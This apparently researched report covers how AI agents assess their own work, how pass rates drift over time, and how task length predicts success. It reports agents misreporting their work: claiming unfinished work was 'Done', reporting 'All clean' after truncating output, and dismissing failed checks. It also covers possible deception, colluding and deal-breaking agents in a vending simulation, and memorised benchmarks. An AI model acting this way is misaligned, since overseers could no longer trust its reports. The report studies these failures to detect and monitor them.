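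Many agents don't check the end state. *DevicesWorld* describes agents that confirmed that a file existed or that a command had run, but not that the contents were right. In RUIBench, Claude Code made 70% of its false claims, and Codex 92%, without looking at the scene again. Yang and colleagues describe similar cases from real software work. In one, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent them to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still unfinished. In another, an agent reported "All clean" after cutting a tool's output down to a line that showed only that 236 files had been checked.

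Overstated success was the most common fault in that study, accounting for 235 (69%) of the 339 false or unsupported claims that an agent had admitted to after a user objected. In the largest group, with 110 claims, the agent described unfinished work as complete. In another 71, it promised behavior under conditions that the code didn't handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result, such as a successful build, as proof that the whole thing worked. The study counted only errors that users noticed, so it may have missed subtler ones.

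Checking each action doesn't necessarily stop agents from claiming success when they have failed. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object. In 60 episodes, reporting failed actions lowered the share of failed episodes in which the agent claimed completion from 88% to 81%, and the success rate stayed at 73%. A robot can place each of three dominoes successfully and still leave them too far apart to knock one another over.

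Training may also reward agents for reports that sound complete, but this is still a hypothesis. Yang and colleagues cite the suggestion that developers reward correct code and complete-sounding answers because honest reporting is harder to measure. They also describe a model trained to predict the results of software tools, which learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. A judge gave it higher scores, although its accuracy had not improved. If developers train agents on the verdicts of judges like those in Advani's study, the agents could learn to end their reports with similar assurances. To test this directly, researchers would have to train two copies of one model, each with a different reward, and compare how often they make false claims.

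### Error and deception

None of these rates measures how often agents lie. A false report is deceptive only if the agent has information that its claim is false and makes the claim anyway to mislead someone. Comparing an agent's closing message with a database can show that the message is wrong, but it doesn't show why the agent made the false claim.

In the VIGIL results, between 65% and 88% of false success reports, depending on the model, came when the robot had made no progress. *Done, But Not Sure* suggests that the model may misjudge the scene or may use the report as a default way to end an episode. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires an intention to deceive.

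An agent's later admission of error also proves little about whether it knowingly made a false report. One agent in the SWE-chat conversations claimed to have repaired a database. After the user objected, it reread its code and found that the code discarded every command, so its admission was based on new evidence. Three cases in *Finding the Right Fit* are more troubling. In each, the agent saw a discrepancy during its own checks, blamed something outside its work, such as its test software, and reported that everything was verified. The item it dismissed was later one of the tests it failed. This looks like careless reasoning, but a record of the agent's text can't rule out that it knowingly misreported the result.

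Better evidence of deception would be a record in which the agent notes that a check failed and then reports that the check passed, especially if it does this more often when reporting success earns a reward. The distinction between error and deception affects the choice of remedy, because a mistaken agent may improve if it has to check the end state again, but a deceptive one could misreport the second check too.

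### Ways to improve self-assessment

The cheapest remedy is to recalibrate the agent's figures. *EmbodiedMonitor* uses the formula

logit(new confidence) = a × logit(stated confidence) + b

where logit(q) is ln(q / (1 − q)), and a program chooses a and b to fit the results of past tasks. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.7, for example, a stated 90% becomes 60% and a stated 70% becomes 43%. The researchers fitted the formula on four-fifths of 100 tasks and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every task had served as a test. For assessments made after the task, the ECE of the eight models had ranged from 9% to 35%. Afterwards it ranged from 9% to 14%.

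Recalibration leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so it can't improve discrimination. For GPT's code reviews, it reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, more than any change of instructions did, but the AUROC remained 0.58. Gemini's judgements about single steps in *EmbodiedMonitor* are an even clearer case, with an AUROC of only 0.53 before recalibration. Recalibration brought their ECE to an almost perfect 0.03% because their nearly identical confidence values then all matched the average accuracy, as agent C's do.

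Still, those robot agents' original confidence after the task helped distinguish their correct assessments from their incorrect ones, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.86. This doesn't directly contradict the near-chance results for code, because the agents in the two studies were estimating different things. The robot agents listed which requirements they had met and gave the probability that the list was right, so a robot that correctly reported a failure counted as correct. The code reviewers had to predict whether the tests would pass.

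Adversarial review, in which the assessor looks for faults before estimating the chance of success, can also improve discrimination. It lowered the share of failed repairs given an estimate of 70% or more from 72% to 45%. One of the failed repairs was a one-line change that requested an extra field from a library catalogue. An ordinary reviewer gave it 85%, but the adversarial reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the field and gave it 25%.

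But some of the benefit comes from lowering all estimates, which helps any overconfident assessor. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones, so recalibration would have worked as well as looking for bugs. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops on failed repairs suggest that these two models found real faults, though with so few tasks the differences could be due to chance.

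Developers can also train an agent to predict its own results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, state its confidence at every step of text-based household tasks. The model attempted each task six times. Its reward at each step was 1 minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its stated confidence and the attempt's final outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Training reduced its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate.

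The improvement in discrimination was smaller. Four versions of the reward raised the AUROC of early estimates by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a version that rewarded only the correct format. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An airline could use such an agent's forecasts to decide which complaints to give it, but they would be less help in deciding which of its replies to send. The training applied to the agent's numerical estimates, so the results don't show whether its closing message would become more honest.

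Another approach is to check the report against the record of the work. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with what the agent did. On 2,356 claims, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These results are far better than those of the judges in Advani's study, but those judges were older and answered a different question. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

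Advani trained a simple program to detect false successes from word patterns in τ²-bench trials. When it flagged 10% of trials for review, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best model judge caught 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, which is acceptable if a person makes the final decision. The word patterns don't carry over well between settings. Training on airline tasks and testing on shop tasks, or the reverse, reduced the AUROC from about 0.83 to below 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, a similar program reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83.

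Imperfect self-reports are most useful for choosing what to check. Suppose an airline's AI agent answers 1,000 complaints and gets 100 wrong, and staff have time to review 200 replies. A random 200 would include about 20 of the wrong replies, leaving about 80 undetected. If the 200 replies in which the agent reported the least confidence included 70 wrong ones, reviewing those instead would leave only 30.

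### When self-reports would be good enough

Someone has to grade a sample of all the replies, including those in which the agent was confident, to learn whether the low-confidence replies contain 70 mistakes or 20. The remedies all need graded results too. Recalibration uses past results to fit a and b, training uses results to assign rewards, and detectors learn from labelled examples. Researchers had to run the tests to find out that looking for bugs helped. Asking the agent, or another copy of it, whether its estimates are reliable would produce another estimate that needs checking.

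Self-reports can still save a lot of work, because not every case has to be graded. But the graded cases must resemble the ones for which the airline will rely on the agent. The drop in accuracy when Advani's program moved from airlines to shops shows how much accuracy can fall even between two fairly similar kinds of customer service.

Suppose the airline will tolerate mistakes in 2% of the replies it sends without review. It should use old complaints to choose a confidence threshold, then collect new complaints and have people grade the replies above that threshold without seeing the agent's estimates or closing claims. If about 150 randomly chosen replies from this group contained no mistakes, the airline could be 95% confident that the group's mistake rate was below 2%. The replies above the threshold would also have to make up a useful share of the total and contain fewer mistakes than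 the rest. Otherwise, the threshold would be no more useful than the agent's ordinary pass rate.

The code reviews in the study by Kaddour and colleagues would fail this test badly, since only about 20% of the repairs that Gemini rated nearly 100% likely to be correct were correct. A much weaker result would be enough for draft replies that staff read before sending, because the agent's confidence would only have to rank the likely mistakes near the top of the list for review.

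## Whether a pass rate holds over time

Suppose the airline's refund agent passes 60% of a set of difficult requests in June. In September it may pass more or fewer, even if the airline hasn't changed it. Longitudinal testing means running the same tests at intervals to see whether the results change.

### What can change after a test

An agent depends on parts that its owner doesn't control. The company that supplies the model can put a new version behind the same name, or keep the model and change the software that serves it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting an electrical property of materials. One model's typical error shifted sharply within one day in November 2024, after OpenAI changed the service behind the model's name.

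The scaffold can change too, including the agent's standing instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when altered instructions reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

Other changes happen outside the model and scaffold. A payment tool may rename a field, or passengers may start asking about a new kind of ticket. Some agents also keep notes between conversations. After one unusual case, the refund agent might record that basic economy refunds need a supervisor's approval, then delay every later refund for that reason.

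| What changes | Can rerunning a fixed test set reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Model or serving software | Yes, if the trials use the same service as customers |
| Scaffold | Yes, if the trials use the version that customers use |
| Tools and websites | Only if the trials use the live ones, not stored copies |
| Users' requests | No, because the test repeats the old requests |
| The agent's stored memory | No, if every trial starts with an empty memory |

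Using stored copies of the tools makes a drop in the pass rate easier to explain, because a redesigned website can't be the cause. The airline could add a few trials with live tools to detect that kind of change. To test the agent's memory, it could start each trial with a copy of the notes the deployed agent has built up. It would also need to add tasks to cover new kinds of request.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

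In mid-2023, many users believed GPT-4 had become worse since its release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

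The drop in working programs came from formatting. The June version put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window, and the checking program couldn't run code with those marks. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. So GPT-4 had become better at writing these programs but worse at following the instruction to return only code.

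In the study, formatting also affected an agent that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia. Its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one March example, the model found the right answer but wrote it in a form the scaffold couldn't read, so the agent returned an error message.

Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized the first version of the study, which had tested only prime numbers and hadn't checked the code without the extra marks. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". They argued that the model's behavior had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost a capability.

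The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites, and the drop remained. But the researchers drew their composites at random, so many were divisible by 2 or 5, while the critics left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version may have identified the easy composites correctly and guessed on the hard ones, which would fit both results. Normal Tech concedes that the distinction doesn't much help a company whose software has stopped working.

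The study also measured how much a model's answers vary by chance. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed, so chance explains little of the 27%. An average score can change little even when many answers change. For example, GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell by about four points, but 12% of its answers were different.

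OpenAI labeled these versions by date, and developers could choose between them, so the study provides little evidence about unannounced changes. Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recording the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download, and none in OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a particular change, although Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly.

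At GPT-4.1's prices, this monitoring costs about 14 cents a year for each model, compared with $332 for an hourly test of 100 algebra questions. A tester can use it to decide when to rerun the full test, but not to determine whether an agent has become worse. Many services don't reveal token probabilities. For those, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes watching prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can alter which one appears.

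### Six changes that made Claude worse

Anthropic has twice published a detailed account of why Claude's work got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers server faults in August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes in spring 2026 to the scaffold of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| What went wrong | Began | Days until the fix |
|---|---|---|
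| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5, 2025 | 30 |
| Servers sometimes produced very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in English answers | August 25, 2025 | 8 |
| A compiler error sometimes removed the most probable token | August 25, 2025 | 10 for one model, 18 for another |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4, 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | March 26, 2026 | 15 |
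| A new instruction limited the length of messages | April 16, 2026 | 4 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, that user's next requests were likely to go there too.

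An ordinary test was very unlikely to catch the fault in its first weeks. If 0.8% of trials went to the wrong server and every one of them failed, a 60% pass rate would fall by only about half a point. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems users reported because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

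The 2026 changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, which developers use to call the models directly. A tester who ran the same models in another scaffold would have found nothing wrong.

The bug that deleted the agent's reasoning was particularly hard to find. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and it then made the agent forgetful and repetitive. A test that starts every trial in a new session and runs it without a break would never trigger it. The change that caused it had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

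The limit on message length also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The reduction in reasoning was a different kind of mistake, because internal tests had shown slightly worse results and Anthropic accepted them in exchange for faster answers. It reversed the decision after users objected.

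Users noticed the problems before Anthropic could explain them. Nolan (2026) reported on their complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, nine days before Anthropic published its findings. Complaints are a useful warning, but both times Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

### Daily trackers

Marginlab, an independent tracker, runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro every day. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the project was prompted by the 2025 faults and always uses the latest release of Claude Code. It can therefore detect a change in the scaffold as well as the model, but the score alone can't show which changed.

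With fifty trials a day, a tester can detect only a large drop in the pass rate. The table assumes a normal pass rate of 60% and independent trials. The last column gives the drop a tester has an 80% chance of detecting with a single check at the 5% significance level.

| Period | Trials | Standard error | Drop found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 6.9 points | 19 points |
| One week | 350 | 2.6 points | 7 points |
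| One month | 1,500 | 1.3 points | 3.5 points |

The four days before Anthropic removed the limit on message length would have provided 200 trials. If the limit lowered this pass rate by three points, the chance of a significant result from those trials would have been about 14%.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's thresholds for a significant change as 13.8 points for 50 trials, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. A real drop equal to the threshold would cross it only about half the time, so a measured change below the threshold doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

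These standard errors are too large if the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks, and too small if a busy server or a broken tool affects many trials on the same day. The tester can check them by measuring how much the daily scores vary when nothing is known to have changed.

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) rerun about 100 short questions, such as naming a bird in a photograph, on 16 models, most of them daily. These are not agent tasks, but they raise the same problem of whether a score holds over time. Over two weeks in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. Sol led on August 17 but trailed on August 23 and 26. The researchers suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release, although they found no steady trend in any model. With averages one point apart and a standard error of only two points in each daily score, chance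 alone would reverse the order on more than a third of days.

### A protocol for repeated testing

The airline could monitor its agent as follows:

1. Freeze the tasks, starting states, success criteria and checkers, and give the whole set a version number.
2. For every trial, record the date, the exact model version, the provider, the reasoning setting, and the versions of the scaffold, instructions and tools.
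3. Run the full set many times over several weeks to establish a baseline for each task and for the average.
4. Rerun the set on a schedule, with the same number of trials each time and through the same service that passengers use.
5. Before the reruns begin, write down what result will raise an alarm and what the airline will do about it.
6. Write some fresh tasks every month and compare the agent's results on them with its results on the frozen ones.

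The baseline should cover different hours and days, because results from the middle of the night may not match the agent's performance in the afternoon. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) found that one model's score on a physics task rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles. The study suggests that providers may save computing power when demand is high, but its data don't establish the cause. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day.

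As a control, the airline could give the same tasks to a second agent that uses a downloaded open model and a fixed scaffold and runs on the airline's own machines. If both agents' scores fall on the same day, the airline should first suspect the test environment. If only the refund agent's score falls, the cause is more likely its model, scaffold or provider.

The choice of tasks affects how quickly a problem can be detected. An agent that passes a task almost every time may still pass it after getting slightly worse. If a fault multiplies the odds of failure by the same small factor on every task, detecting it takes nearly four times as many trials on tasks with a 93% pass rate as on tasks with a 50% pass rate. A monitoring set should therefore contain many tasks that the agent passes only some of the time, even though they make each day's score noisier.

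Fresh tasks help detect memorisation. If a new version of the agent gains ten points on the frozen tasks but only two on the fresh ones, its developer may have trained the model on the frozen set. The fresh tasks might instead be harder, so the airline should run the control agent on both sets. Keeping the tasks private reduces the risk of memorisation, which is why Cummins-Mburu and colleagues don't publish theirs.

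After an alarm, the airline should run the old and new versions on the same day if both are still available. It should also read some of the failed trials, because a change in answer format needs a different fix from a change in ability.

### Alarm rules for daily checks

If the agent never changes, a rule with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day has a 79% chance of raising at least one in 30 days. Over a year, the airline would investigate about 18 false alarms.

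Chauvin and colleagues' hourly checks added up to about 375,000 comparisons, so testing each at the 5% level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. They instead reported a change only when the difference between two successive days was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

Factories use control charts to monitor production for the same reason. The simplest chart raises an alarm when a day's score is more than three standard errors below the baseline, which for the refund agent means below about 39%. False alarms would occur about once every two years, but if the pass rate fell from 60% to 53%, the chart would take about six weeks on average to detect the drop.

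A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, reacts faster because it adds up small shortfalls from one day to the next:

new total = max(0, old total + baseline − today's score − allowance)

With a baseline of 60 and an allowance of 3.5, a score of 50% adds 6.5 to the total and a score of 62% subtracts 5.5. The airline could raise an alarm when the total passes 35. If the pass rate fell by seven points, the total would grow by 3.5 a day on average and reach 35 in about ten days. False alarms would occur less than once every two years. A lasting drop of three points would take nearly eight weeks to detect, because the allowance offsets most of it.

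These figures hold only if the baseline is accurate. If the airline's estimate is 1.3 points too high, the chart will raise a false alarm every seven or eight months. A baseline of 1,500 trials has a standard error of about that size, so the airline should use a large number of trials to set the baseline.

A sequential test is better suited to a single question, such as whether yesterday's update made the agent worse. The airline starts at 1 and multiplies by 5/6 after each pass and by 5/4 after each failure. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 50% pass rate divided by its probability at 60%. If the true rate is still 60%, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the airline checks. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the number reaches 20 after about 150 trials on average, or three days at 50 trials a day.

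The same test works badly as a permanent monitor. The number shrinks almost to zero during months of normal results, and a later fault would take months to bring it back up. CUSUM avoids this because its total can't fall below zero.

### Trials that last a simulated year

Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, also covers a long period, but within a single trial. The agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The test measures whether an agent stays coherent over thousands of decisions. To detect a provider's later change to the model, someone would have to run the test again and compare the results.

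The Decoder reported that each run of the original version took about 2,000 interactions, 25 million tokens and five to ten hours of real time. Some runs earned more than a human did, while others collapsed, sometimes with the agent turning to conspiracy theories. Someone who watched only one run could therefore think the agent was excellent or useless.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the benchmark, which covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's average final bank balance across five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, and the best models make a small fraction of that.

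In a competitive version of the test in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Its rivals on the same simulated street were GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents coordinated prices by email, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. An agent's balance in this version depends partly on its rivals, so it isn't comparable with the human estimate, which is for a machine without rivals.

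An average from a handful of runs is also a poor measure of dependability. Five similar years could average $11,182, but so could four that ended near $14,000 and one that ended with nothing. A shop owner would care about the difference, so testers should publish the balance from every run. Results can also depend on who serves the model. AIgazine reports that Kimi K2 Thinking did better on Vending-Bench through its maker's own service than through another company's.

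### When to replace a fixed test

A fixed test can become less useful over time. Agents may become so good that its tasks no longer distinguish between them, developers may train on the answers, or a change in the world may make an answer wrong. If the airline extended its refund period from 24 to 48 hours, the correct response to the passenger who asks for a refund after thirty hours would change from refusing it to granting it.

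SWE-bench Pro, the source of Marginlab's tasks, has nearly reached this point. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* lists a November 2026 score of 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, averaged over five trials. OpenAI considers about 30% of the public tasks broken, so if Anthropic used them, memory or lucky guesses may account for part of that score.

But each replacement interrupts the record of scores. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in two of its indices. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists three other tests, and not DeepSWE, for version 2.1 of the company's coding index. A score from this version can't show whether an agent is better than one scored only on an earlier version.

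Repairs and upgrades cause smaller breaks in comparability. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* includes a test that had 28 tasks corrected in version 2.1, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to the scaffold in February 2026. A reader comparing scores from before and after that upgrade could credit the model with a gain that came from the scaffold.

Comparable results matter more than fresh tasks when the goal is to detect a decline. The airline wants to know whether the agent still does what it did in June, and an old task is useful for checking this as long as its answer is still correct and the agent doesn't pass it every time. Old tasks are a serious problem when choosing between new agents, because memorisation may give one agent an advantage. The airline could keep a fixed set of tasks for monitoring, remove tasks only when their answers become wrong,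 and use fresh tasks when it chooses a new agent.

When the airline replaces the core, it should run the old and new sets together on the same agents for a few weeks. If the current agent scores 80% on the old set and 55% on the new one, the airline can treat 55% as that agent's new baseline. It shouldn't assume that every other agent would also lose 25 points, since an agent that had memorised the old tasks would lose more.

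## Whether test results predict performance in use

Refund requests take the airline's staff about ten minutes each. Suppose the airline now wants its agent to rebook families who have missed a connecting flight, a job that takes staff two hours. None of the test tasks is that long, so the airline has to guess how far the agent's success rate will fall. The passengers, the software and the consequences of a mistake may also differ between the test and ordinary use.

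### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring agents by the length of task they can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

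For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the task and uses the average time of those who succeed as its length. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which it is 80%. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and code checks the results.

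GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. Seven months later, Cotra (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

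METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week here means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is the same as for GPT-5, then GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a little over seven hours.

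The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes in METR's data are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones. If customer service followed the same pattern, results on the airline's ten-minute refunds would predict performance on 25-minute jobs better than on two-hour ones.

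### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose each minute of human work carries the same risk that the agent will fail, however much it has already done. An hour-long task is then like six ten-minute tasks in a row, and the agent has to succeed at all six. Its success rate falls exponentially, as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life. It completes half of the tasks of length h, a quarter of those of length 2h, and in general

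success rate at length t = 2^(−t/h)

Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives

t = h × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

This is the formula Sinha and colleagues used, with human time in place of steps. It gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h and a 99% horizon of 0.014h. Under this formula, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

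Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did, based on horizons then doubling every seven months. If they doubled every 3.6 months, the delay would be about 22 months.

The model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. But its predictions for the 80% horizon were too high. It predicted 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where METR estimated 15, and 44 minutes for GPT-5, where METR estimated 25.

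In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant risk. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a later analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula:

success rate at length t = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the risk is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Every agent had a k below 1, most of them around 0.6. Human testers had a k of about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

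A third account, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, treats the task as an opponent with a rating, as in chess, and explains the data about as well as the constant-risk account. In its simplest form, the success rate is h/(h + t), where t is the task's duration and h is the duration at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. All three formulas give the same 50% horizon, but they give different horizons for 99% success.

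| Formula | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99% horizon if h is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.32h | 0.014h | 35 minutes |
| Task as a rated opponent | 0.25h | 0.010h | 24 minutes |
| Falling risk, k = 0.6 | 0.15h | 0.0009h | 2 minutes |

METR estimates the 80% horizon at 0.25 hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.18 hours for GPT-5. That counts against constant risk but doesn't settle what happens at 99%, where Ord calls the horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. An airline that needs 99% success therefore has to test for it on tasks of the length it cares about.

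METR's data compare short tasks with long ones and don't follow the risk within a task, so the falling risk doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy, it completes 70% of one-hour tasks. At a constant risk, it would then complete 0.7⁵, or 17%, of five-hour tasks, but it actually completes 31%, because nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks. The risk appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in the original essay.

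There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ this much. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have agreed on only about one task in 32. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore closer to agent A, which fails the same tasks every time, than the 50% figure suggests. Its pass^8 on these tasks would be at least 33%, compared with 0.4% for coin tosses.

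### Short and long tasks in one study

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) deliberately varied task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four bands by the estimated time a human would need. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 trials. The table shows pass@1 with the simpler scaffold for four of the models, and the average for all ten.

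| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | 120 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Every model did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but most declined far less than they would have if the risk of failure per minute were constant. At a constant risk, MiniMax's 93.9% pass rate on five-minute tasks would fall to 0.939²⁴, or 22%, on two-hour tasks, but it passed 83% of them.

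Khanal and colleagues conclude instead that success falls faster with task length than it would under a constant risk of failure. For Qwen3 30B, one of their two examples, they calculate that a constant risk would give 33% success in the third band, treating those tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones. By their own definitions, the tasks are at least six times as long. A factor of six lowers the prediction to 19%, slightly below the 22% they observed.

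The kind of work mattered more than its length. The researchers measured partial completion of failed tasks with a "graceful degradation score", the weighted share of subtasks completed. Between the shortest and longest groups of tasks, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software engineering and from 0.80 to 0.63 for web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The airline would probably learn more from counting the actions a rebooking requires than from timing its staff.

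Scores on the shortest tasks roughly predicted how the models ranked on the longest. The rank correlation was about 0.80 (1 would be identical order), and the same four models led on both. But a short test was a poor way to choose between models with similar scores. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about one point apart on the shortest tasks and 20 points apart on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on the shortest tasks and came fourth on the longest.

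An agent's success rate is harder to predict than its rank among other agents, because errors accumulate over the steps of a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* argues that passing a test at its usual length is almost no evidence of how an agent will perform twenty steps further on. It recommends testing at several lengths and fitting a curve to the results. The airline could add test rebookings for one passenger, two passengers and a family of five.

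The variance amplification factor, one of two less useful measures in *Beyond pass@1*, compares how much pass rates vary from task to task in the two longer bands and in the two shorter ones. It was between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four strongest models and as low as 0.26 for the weakest, and Khanal and colleagues advise companies to prefer models with a high value. The factor mostly reflects the pass rates themselves. With variance calculated as p(1 − p), MiniMax's fall from 93.9% in the shorter bands to 83.2% in the longer ones would by itself multiply the variance by 2.4. A model that stayed at 93.9% would be the better choice, but its factor would be only about 1.

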